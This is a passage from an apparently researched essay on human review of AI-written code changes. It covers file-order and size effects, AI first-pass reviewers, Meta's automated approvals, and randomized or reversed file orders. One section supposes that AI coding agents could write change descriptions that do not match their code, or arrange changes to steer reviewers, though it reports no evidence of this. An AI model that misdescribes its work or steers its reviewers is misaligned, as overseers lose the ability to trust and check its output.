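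Reviewers in the jEdit experiment caught swapped arguments less than half as often in the large change as in the small one, and in the experiment with 106 developers, detection was 17 percentage points lower in the last file than in the first. Whether the cause is memory, fading attention, fatigue or haste, it lies in the reviewer, who has the same limits when an AI agent wrote the code and usually sees the files in the same alphabetical order. This is the strongest reason to expect similar results for AI-written changes. Participants also could not consult the author, so in that respect the experiments were more like reviewing an AI-written change than a colleague's work.

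However, reviewers might read code differently if they know that AI wrote it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees now scrutinizes every change as if an intern had written it, which could reduce missed defects at every file position. Other interviewees, and 53% of the survey respondents, have less patience than they used to. One interviewee checks every condition when a person wrote the code, and another said that knowing AI wrote all of it raises the question of whether the change is the right one at all. A reviewer who checks conditions only in human-written code would be more likely to miss an AI-written discount that wrongly excludes customers at level 2, wherever the file appears in the review.

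#### Different defects in different places

If AI agents make different mistakes than people do, the effects of file order and change size may be larger or smaller. More survey respondents said that subtly incorrect code had become more common than said it had become rarer. Interviewees described changes that pass their tests and fix the immediate problem but do damage elsewhere. In one case, an AI-written fix introduced a fault that affected how everyone views email nearly all the time, and the team noticed the fault only after merging the fix.

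Defects of this kind are delocalized, and some of the code that a reviewer needs to see may be outside the change. This is also true when an agent writes a new function that duplicates an existing one. Of the respondents, 39% said such duplication had become more common and 26% said it had become less common. Reordering the changed files will not show the reviewer the original function. For such defects, familiarity with the rest of the project probably matters more than file position.

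Repetition works in the other direction. Suppose an agent misunderstands the currency and makes the same error in five files, and a reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing it in each. If the chances are independent, the probability of noticing it at least once is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

A reviewer who notices one instance of the repeated error can ask the agent to correct all five. If the five defects were unrelated and the reviewer had the same 40% chance of noticing each, they would find only two on average. Assuming that the reviewer's chances of noticing each repeat are independent overstates the chance of catching the error, because someone who misses it once is likely to miss it again for the same reason. Still, reviewers who never reach the end of a change have a chance to catch a mistake that recurs throughout it, but not one that occurs only in the last file.

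The polish of AI-written code could make defects harder to notice. Reviewers of human-written code can treat clumsy names, missing tests or a vague description as hints that the author was careless, and read more closely there. AI-written code may offer fewer such hints, though the survey's support for this idea is mixed. Descriptions have improved, but respondents were evenly split on whether code now breaks the project's conventions more or less often. A good description could also help reviewers understand the change or make them less careful. That loss of care is one possible reason why reviewers at Cisco found hardly any defects in changes that the authors had annotated.

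#### Nobody to explain the code

When a colleague wrote the gift-card change, the reviewer could ask whether `amount` was in cents. The author would know or check, and might discover the mistake while answering. About half of the survey respondents who were asked said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain their own changes. Some interviewees ended up exchanging comments with an agent through a human go-between.

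A reviewer can question the agent directly, and an agent with access to the whole project may give a better answer than a colleague who has forgotten the details. The bigger problem may be that some authors submit an agent's work without looking at it, so the reviewer is the first person to read it. Developers who write code by hand have read it at least once. An unread change may contain more defects when review begins, and more will then get through even if the reviewer finds the same share of them. For example, a reviewer who finds 40% of defects would miss three in a change with five and six in a change with ten.

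Self-review before submission would address this. Respondents chose it as one of their two most helpful practices more often than any other in a list of 14 (27%). *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), drawing on a survey of 239 practitioners, likewise argues that projects should make AI use, ownership and supporting evidence visible before a reviewer spends time on a change.

#### Beyond seven files

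The weakest step in the argument is applying the experimental results to long changes. The experiments used changes of five to seven files with at most 490 displayed lines, and their results can't safely be extrapolated linearly. Detection in the jEdit experiment was no lower at 490 lines than at 233, and the position experiment compared only the first and last of five files. The 8.7% drop in odds that Rahman and colleagues reported for each additional file applies to comments, not detection.

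In a very long change, a simpler limit may take over. At the speed of the jEdit participants in the 490-line change, about 1,230 lines an hour, a 5,000-line change takes four hours. Suppose a reviewer gives it one hour, starts at the top, and finds 35% of the defects in the code they reach:

| Lines in the change | Share reached in an hour | Share of all defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 490 | 100% | 35% |
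| 1,230 | 100% | 35% |
| 2,500 | 49% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 9% |

A reviewer who stops before the last file of the 5,000-line change has no chance of noticing a defect there, which is a much larger position effect than the 17 points in the experiment with 106 developers. Another reviewer might skim all 5,000 lines at the same high speed, in which case position would hardly matter but detection would be poor everywhere. The existing experiments can't show which behavior is more common.

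The size effect very probably runs in the same direction for long AI-written changes, and the position effect probably also holds for defects that a reader can see within one file. However, the numbers measured for these effects cannot be applied to AI-written changes.

### AI reviewers as a first pass

If people can't read everything, an AI can review the code first. Newman and colleagues found that some teams run an AI review automatically when an author submits a change, while others expect authors to run one beforehand and deal with its comments. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of approvals at a financial technology startup, cites GitHub's September 2026 announcement that Copilot's code review could also approve pull requests.

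An AI reviewer doesn't get bored or rushed, so some explanations of the human position effect don't apply to it. It may still miss more defects in long changes or late files, and this may depend on how the tool presents the code to the model. If the tool supplies the entire change at once, length and order could affect what the model detects. Supplying one file at a time removes file order as a factor, but the model would then check the refund code without the gift-card file and could easily miss the mismatch between euros and cents.

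Neither the Meta study nor the survey reports how AI reviewers' defect detection varies with the length of a change or the position within it. In the survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. This figure reflects only the issues that somebody noticed later.

The design of the experiment with 106 developers would also work very well for testing AI reviewers. A researcher could put the same seeded defect in the first, middle or last file, vary the number of other files, and run the AI reviewer hundreds of times on each version. There would be no dropouts, and the groups could be large enough to measure small differences. The result might hold for only one model and one tool, so a company would do better to repeat the test on its own setup than to rely on a published figure.

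A defect's position would also affect how much a team gains from running the AI reviewer several times, which 55% of respondents had done or seen. If the model has a 50% chance of catching a defect on each run and the runs are independent, two runs catch it 75% of the time. But if the model overlooks a defect because it comes late in a long input, the next run may miss it too. Some interviewees noticed that several agents or passes would find the same issues. Changing the file order between runs might help, but that also needs testing.

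The human reviewer may also miss the defects that the AI reviewer misses. Among respondents who encountered AI comments, 57% used them to understand the change or guide their attention. Suppose that the human and the AI each miss half of the defects in late files. If their misses are unrelated, a quarter of these defects get past both. But a person who looks only where the AI has commented will miss everything the AI missed, so half of the defects get through, the same as with no human reviewer. Forty-six percent of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

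Reviewers can lower this risk by reading the riskiest files before they look at the AI's comments, and by using AI more to look things up than to judge the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a map of each change that links functions and classes to evidence about them, so that reviewers can look up what they need instead of having to remember it. This would be most useful for delocalized defects. For example, a reviewer looking at the refund call could ask what unit the balance uses and get the answer with a link to the line that sets it.

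### Should people stop reading every line?

Some researchers and companies would end human review altogether. Monperrus argues in *The end of code review* (2026) that coding agents supersede human inspection. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Experienced developers found about a third of the defects in a change of 490 lines, and at Meta the amount of code per developer has roughly tripled in a year. If reviewers will miss most of the defects in a long change, their time might be better spent deciding whether the change should exist, designing tests, or checking how the program behaves. Review also delays the steps that follow it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that large gains in coding shrink before they reach users, which is consistent with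 a human bottleneck. In Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff reports it, software output grows by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does.

The best practical evidence for this side comes from Meta, whose automated system reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. A change has to pass fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of an incident, and an AI reviewer whose confidence that every edit is safe must be at least eight out of ten. Changes the system reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. A footnote adds that experts examined the incidents and found none that a human reviewer had detected, which seems to mean that human review would not have prevented them.

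But the system chose those changes because they looked safe. Adams and colleagues say that their risk model can, for example, catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. The flagged changes would then have six times the average incident rate and the rest 0.44 times, a ratio of about 13 to 1, even if every change got the same review. The low incident rate therefore shows that Meta can identify changes that hardly need review, but not that the AI reviewer does as well as a person on the others. The rates also cover all the changes that the system examined, including the 38% that it didn't merge itself.

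The rules for automatic approval exclude any change that has a high estimated review effort or substantially alters the code's structure, so people still review the long and complicated ones. This kind of automation leaves human reviewers with fewer changes, but harder ones on average, which makes the effects of change size and file position more important for them.

Woodruff responds to the productivity argument by saying that the review bottleneck is useful. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data received many more pull requests and sent more of them back, but saw no significant change in bug reports per developer. He infers that reviewers are catching the additional problems. That is reasonable, but stable bug reports could also mean that AI-written code has no more bugs than earlier code, or that users haven't found the extra bugs yet. Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages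 and that companies paying for this kind of analytics may be unusually disciplined.

A further objection is that reviewers can't judge only the design and leave the lines to a machine, because some lines decide whether the design works. For example, refunding purchases to the gift card is a sound design, but one wrong argument in a function call can give a customer 20 cents back for a €20 purchase. Reading code is also how many developers learn what is in their product. One interviewee was reluctant to let a review agent run unattended for this reason, and according to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. If developers stop reading code, fewer of them will eventually be able to do the high-level review either. The security organization OWASP and the Linux distribution Debian require human review of every change, citing security and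 the need for someone to be responsible.

The two sides disagree less about ordinary work than they appear to. Hardly anyone needs to read 800 lines of automatic renaming carefully, and few people would want a change to the code that issues refunds to go unread. Reviewers already read everything in between selectively. A team that accepts this can decide openly which files need careful human review and record which ones nobody read. Otherwise, which files get a careful reading will depend on their order in the list and when the reviewer loses patience.

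## Can the order of files be made neutral?

If reviewers read the top of a list more carefully than the bottom, whoever sets the order of the files also decides which code gets the better reading, usually without meaning to. Rahman and colleagues argue that tools should stop treating alphabetical order as a neutral default. But it isn't obvious what a neutral order would be. The word could mean that

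- every file gets equal attention in each review,
- every file gets equal attention on average, over many reviews, or
- the author of a change can't influence which of its files get more attention.

Shuffling the files can make attention equal on average. No order can make it equal in each review.

### Equal attention

If reviewers pay more attention to whatever comes first, swapping two equally long, difficult and interesting files only changes which one gets more attention. Longer lists have the same problem because they too have a top and a bottom. Attention could still be equal by luck, if the last file were interesting enough to make up for its position, but nobody could rely on that.

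Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, make the same point about websites that rank people or products, such as Airbnb and LinkedIn. Their solution is to judge a whole series of rankings instead of a single one. If *a* is the attention that someone receives in a ranking and *r* is their relevance to the search, the series is fair when

(sum of *a* over all rankings) / (sum of *r* over all rankings)

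is the same for everyone. Attention is then proportional to relevance, and equal attention is the special case in which everyone is equally relevant. The proportional version suits code better. In the gift-card change, 120 lines of new logic deserve more of a reviewer's time than five lines of settings, so strictly equal attention would be a mistake even if a tool could arrange it.

However, averaging over a series helps people more than it helps code. A driver near the bottom of today's ranking can be near the top tomorrow and earn the money then. If a reviewer misses a defect in the last file of today's change, the defect reaches users, and putting that file first next month doesn't undo the damage. A random order gives every file the same risk of a poor reading but doesn't remove that risk.

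### What authors can influence

Alphabetical order gives authors some control over position, because they name the files. The gift-card developer called the new file `payments/giftcard.py`, which is third of five in GitHub's list. It would have been last if the developer had called it `vouchers/giftcard.py`. Existing files are harder to move, since the diff shows a rename, but an author can push any file down the list by adding harmless files that sort before it. Sorting by size has a similar weakness, because an author can make a file the largest by adding comments to it.

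A tool can take control of file order away from authors by drawing a random order after they submit a change. It would have to keep that order if an author withdrew and resubmitted the change, or the author could keep resubmitting until a convenient order came up. Authors would still influence reviewers' attention, because they tell reviewers where to look when they write the description and decide how many other files to include with the one that matters.

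Few authors are likely to choose names for this purpose, and no published study appears to have found AI coding agents arranging changes to steer reviewers. The closest research is about how agents describe their changes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines descriptions that don't match the code, and warns that agents could produce misleading explanations at scale. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were, on average, slightly more similar to the code than people's were (0.83 against 0.78 on one measure, where 1 is the maximum). But a description can be similar to the code without showing whether the code is correct. For example, "refund purchases to the gift card" resembles the refund code even if that code confuses euros with cents.

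Presentation may affect how reviewers respond. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests when the descriptions were more structured, but it cautions that these pull requests may have contained easier changes or better code. This isn't evidence that the agents intended to steer reviewers. But a rule that keeps authors from choosing where files appear would work the same way for people and agents, whatever their intentions.

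### Rotating names on ballots

Elections have a similar problem, and California has used a lottery to deal with it since 1975, when the state's Supreme Court ruled against listing incumbents first or listing candidates alphabetically. As Ho and Imai (2008) describe in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, officials put the 26 letters into identical capsules, shake them in a container and draw them one at a time. This random alphabet sets the order of the candidates in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the name at the top moves to the bottom and the others move up one place. With five candidates, each is at the top in 16 districts.

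The draw takes place after officials have certified nearly all the candidates, so a party can't pick someone for a convenient surname. Drawing the file order after submission would serve the same purpose in code review.

Ho and Imai used the lottery to measure how much candidates gained from being first. They analyzed 473 candidates in statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. These are some of the average gains, in percentage points of the vote:

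| | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The effect for the two main parties in general elections is indistinguishable from zero. In primaries, where voters can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart, every candidate gained from being listed first. Ho and Imai estimate that a different order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries. They attribute the pattern to the effort of learning about each candidate, which matters more when voters have little other information. If reviewers behave similarly, file order should most affect those who don't know the project and can't tell from a file's name whether it is risky. This is only an analogy, because choosing one name from a list is quite different from checking every file in a change.

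Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied over 29,000 local elections in California and found that candidates listed first still received more votes when a lottery set the ballot order. Rotating the order across districts works in statewide elections because officials add up the votes from all the districts, so each candidate's good and bad positions largely cancel out. A change with only one reviewer has no other reviews to combine. The closest equivalent in code review is to have several reviewers read the same change in different orders.

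Rotation can also go wrong when the draw happens only once. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush's share of the vote was 9.4 points higher in districts where he was first on the ballot than where he was last. But the share of registered Republicans, which ballot order can't have affected, varied in almost the same way. The fixed rotation happened to put Bush first in more Republican districts. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other places combined, the gap shrank to about one point and was not statistically significant. A review tool that drew one random alphabet for a whole project would make this problem worse, since the folder `tests` might be last for years. Making a new draw for every change would be better.

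### The cost of a random order

Whether a random order helps depends on what is known about where the defects are. Suppose a change has two files and one defect, and a reviewer finds the defect 61% of the time if it is in the first file and 36% of the time if it is in the last, which were the rates for the corner-case defect in the experiment with 106 developers.

If the defect is equally likely to be in either file, the reviewer finds it 48.5% of the time on average, in any order. Shuffling the files therefore gains nothing and loses nothing. Now suppose that one file is new and complicated, and contains the defect with probability 0.8:

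| Order | Chance of finding the defect |
|---|---|
| Complicated file first | 0.8 × 61% + 0.2 × 36% = 56% |
| Random | 48.5% |
| Complicated file last | 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 61% = 41% |

A random order works like insurance. It costs 7.5 points compared with the good order and saves 7.5 compared with the bad one.

Random order also gives the best guarantee against an author who knows the tool's rule and wants to hide a defect. With any fixed order, that author can put the defect in the last file, where the reviewer finds it 36% of the time. Suppose instead that the tool puts file A before file B with probability *p*. The reviewer's probability of finding a defect is then 36% + *p* × 25 points if it is in A, and 61% − *p* × 25 points if it is in B. The author will choose the file with the lower probability, and that lower probability is highest when *p* is one half, which makes both 48.5%.

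Few teams review code by colleagues who are trying to hide defects, so most probably don't need the protection of a random order. For them, an order based on risk is better than a random one if it puts the defective file first more than half the time. A public project that accepts changes from strangers has more reason to use a random order.

Biega and colleagues' program reorders each ranking to even out the attention items have received so far, but limits the loss of ranking quality. At the strictest setting, it can swap only items with equal scores. A review tool could sort files by risk and shuffle those with equal scores. The files with the highest risk scores would stay at the top, and ties would no longer be broken alphabetically. An author could still try to get a low risk score for a file, so this method offers less protection than a full shuffle.

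### Shuffling without separating related files

A full shuffle would often separate files that reviewers need to read together. The gift-card and refund files, which contain the two halves of the cents-and-euros mistake, are next to each other in alphabetical order. In a random order of five files, they are adjacent only 40% of the time, and with 20 files, any given pair is adjacent only 10% of the time. Under Baum's grouping theory, this would be a serious fault. The jEdit experiment did not establish that grouping helps reviewers find more defects, but the position effect is also unproven for defects that span two files. For the cents-and-euros mistake, I would prioritize grouping over random order.

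A tool could avoid the choice by shuffling groups of files. In the gift-card change, the gift-card file, the refund file and the gift-card test could form one group, with the checkout and settings files on their own. If the gift-card file always leads its group, so that reviewers see the function before the code that calls it, the refund file can never be first in the list. The tool could shuffle the files inside the group as well, but the result would still be uneven:

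| | Chance of first place | Chance of last place | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Refund file | 1/9 | 1/9 | 3 |

The file with five lines of settings would come first three times as often as the refund code. This matters a lot if only the first file benefits, but not if attention declines steadily down the list, because both files have the same average place. The tool could correct for this by choosing the first group with probability proportional to its number of files, which would give every file a one-in-five chance of coming first.

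Rotation, as on California's ballots, is simpler. The tool keeps the alphabetical list but starts the reviewer at a random file, and continues from the top after reaching the end. Every file is then equally likely to be in every place. Two neighboring files stay together unless the reviewer starts at the second one, so the gift-card and refund files would be neighbors 80% of the time, and a pair in a 20-file change 95% of the time. Otherwise the two files are at opposite ends of the list, which is the worst arrangement for them. The tool could rule out those starting points, but then each file would no longer be equally likely to be in every place.

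Rotation would also preserve much of what developers like about alphabetical order. The panel beside the diffs could stay as it is, and only the starting point would change from one review to the next. It would have to stay fixed within a review, or people would lose their place when they came back after a break. Nobody seems to have tried rotation with reviewers.

### Two reviewers, opposite orders

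With two reviewers, a tool can give each file a turn near the top in the same review, by showing one person the list from top to bottom and the other the reverse. Suppose again that a reviewer finds a defect 61% of the time in the first of two files and 36% of the time in the last, and that the two reviewers work independently. If both have the defective file first, they both miss the defect with a probability of 0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 0.15, so at least one of them finds it 85% of the time. The other cases follow in the same way:

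| | Defect in file A | Defect in file B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, A first | 61% | 36% | 48.5% |
| Two reviewers, both with A first | 85% | 59% | 72% |
| Two reviewers, opposite orders | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Opposite orders make detection equal in the two files and also raise the average. This is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Let *a* be the probability of missing a defect in the first file and *b* the probability of missing it in the last. If the defect is equally likely to be in either file, two reviewers with the same order both miss it with an average probability of (*a*² + *b*²)/2. With opposite orders, the probability is *ab*. Since a square is never negative,

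(*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* ≥ 0, and therefore *ab* ≤ (*a*² + *b*²)/2.

So opposite orders are never worse on average. They improve detection by (*a* − *b*)²/2, which is 0.25²/2, or about three percentage points, in this example. The gain shrinks quickly as the position effect gets smaller, because it depends on the square of that effect. With the 17-point effect averaged over both defects in the experiment, the gain is only 1.4 points. Adding the second reviewer raises detection by more than 20 points in either order.

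Real reviewers are not independent, since some defects are hard for everyone. This makes opposite orders more useful. In the extreme case, two reviewers with the same order would notice the same defects, so the second would add nothing and the average would stay at 48.5%. With opposite orders, one would always have the defective file first, and together they would find 61%. The result would be different if the second reviewer read the first one's comments and stopped looking wherever there were none, so the tool would need to hide the comments until both had finished.

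The proof also assumes that nobody knows which file is more likely to contain the defect. If the complicated file contains it with probability 0.8, two reviewers who both start there find it 80% of the time, compared with 75% if they use opposite orders. With these detection rates, starting both reviewers at the complicated file is better when that probability exceeds about 62%.

In longer lists, neither reviewer sees the middle files near the top. This hardly matters if detection falls steadily from 61% to 36% over five files, because at least one of the two reviewers would find a defect in the middle file 73% of the time, close to the 75% at the ends. But if only the first file has the advantage and the other four are all at 36%, detection would be 75% at the two ends and 59% for the three files between them. An author who knew the rule could then put a file in the middle, where its defects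 are less likely to be found. The experiment measured only the first and last places, so it can't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

#### The same idea with mammograms

A very large trial tested opposite orders in breast cancer screening. In England, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms in batches, normally in the same order. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, expected specialists to detect fewer cancers as they tired. If so, reversing the order for one specialist would mean the two were least tired when examining different women's mammograms. Screening records from eight centers suggested that this might catch one more cancer for every 2,000 women.

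The researchers randomly assigned 37,724 batches, with a median of 35 women each, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. Among almost 1.2 million women, readers detected cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 percentage points lower with opposite orders to 0.04 higher, which excludes the 0.05-point increase the researchers had hoped for.

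The reason seems to be that detection didn't fall, so *a* and *b* were equal and there was nothing to gain. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, reanalyzed the trial's data and found no decline in the share of cancers detected, even after readers had examined 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Readers became more accurate overall. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from about 74 seconds per woman to 55.

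This result should lower expectations for opposite orders in code review, but it doesn't settle whether they would help. The experiment with 106 developers found a position effect, while the mammogram readers had none to correct. The tasks also differ. Screening specialists examine at least 5,000 cases a year and have their performance checked regularly. One woman's mammograms don't help a reader understand the next woman's, so reversing the order doesn't make them harder to understand, whereas reading code backwards would show the refund call before the function it uses. Mammogram readers also record a decision for every woman, while a code reviewer can approve a change without having opened the last file.

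### Marks, sign-offs and checklists

If reviewers neglect late files because they never get to them, requiring a decision on each file might help more than reordering the list. GitHub and Bitbucket already offer the mildest version of this, letting reviewers mark files as viewed and showing them how many are left. If a file changes afterwards, both remove the mark (GitHub, *Mark files as viewed*; Atlassian, *Stay focused by marking PR files as reviewed*). When an author revises a long change, this helps reviewers notice edits to files they have already finished, which are otherwise easy to miss.

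Rahman and colleagues would go further by showing which files reviewers have opened, commented on or left untouched, and by warning reviewers before approval if their comments are concentrated in a few files. They also suggest asking reviewers to explicitly acknowledge each file. They did not test any of these ideas.

Such indicators can reveal that nobody opened a file, but not that somebody read it badly. In the experiment with 106 developers, the last file was on the screen for an average of about six minutes. Most participants would presumably have marked it as viewed and filled the progress bar, yet only 36% of those who had the corner-case defect there found it. The warning about concentrated comments could also do harm. Problems are often concentrated in a few files, so the comments should be too, and a reviewer can clear the warning by writing "looks fine" on the others.

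A checklist asks more of reviewers than a tick, because it tells them what to look for. The most relevant test is the experiment at an Indian outsourcing company that reused the three jEdit changes. The researchers randomly assigned developers to one of three conditions:

- Some reviewed without any help.
- Some had a checklist of 18 items beside the code, with at least one item relevant to each defect. The tool warned them if they tried to finish with items unchecked.
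- Some had a guided version of the same checklist. It took them through the change one class and one method at a time, highlighted the code in question, and made them mark each item before they could continue.

The guided version is similar to requiring a sign-off for each part of the change, since reviewers couldn't finish without going through every part. If reviewers miss defects in code that appears late mainly because they skip it, the guided version should have helped most in large changes.

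The guided checklist was associated with better detection in the small change (p < 0.05), but the association disappeared when the researchers controlled for stress, review time and hours already worked that day. In large change A, with the same controls, people who used it found a smaller share of the defects (p < 0.1). In large change B, users of the ordinary checklist found more defects per minute than people without help. The guided version also took half an hour longer on average, and its users rated it as less usable the longer they spent on the reviews. The researchers suspect that it left people too little freedom to review in their own way.

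These results are too weak to count for or against checklists. Participants found few defects. In large change B, all three groups together could have found at most about 16. The researchers ran many comparisons on these small numbers, and some would come out significant by chance. More than half of the participants had also worked over eight hours before they started. The experiment does show that making people visit every piece of code doesn't guarantee that they find its defects.

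A simpler instruction may work better, at least for one kind of defect. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) describes an experiment by Braz and colleagues in which developers were much more likely to find security defects when asked to focus on security. Giving them a security checklist as well did not improve detection further. The author of a change can make this request in one sentence of the description, and it applies to the last file as much as to the first. But it might draw attention away from ordinary mistakes, such as the missing discount at level 2, so a team would need to decide which defects it most wants to catch.
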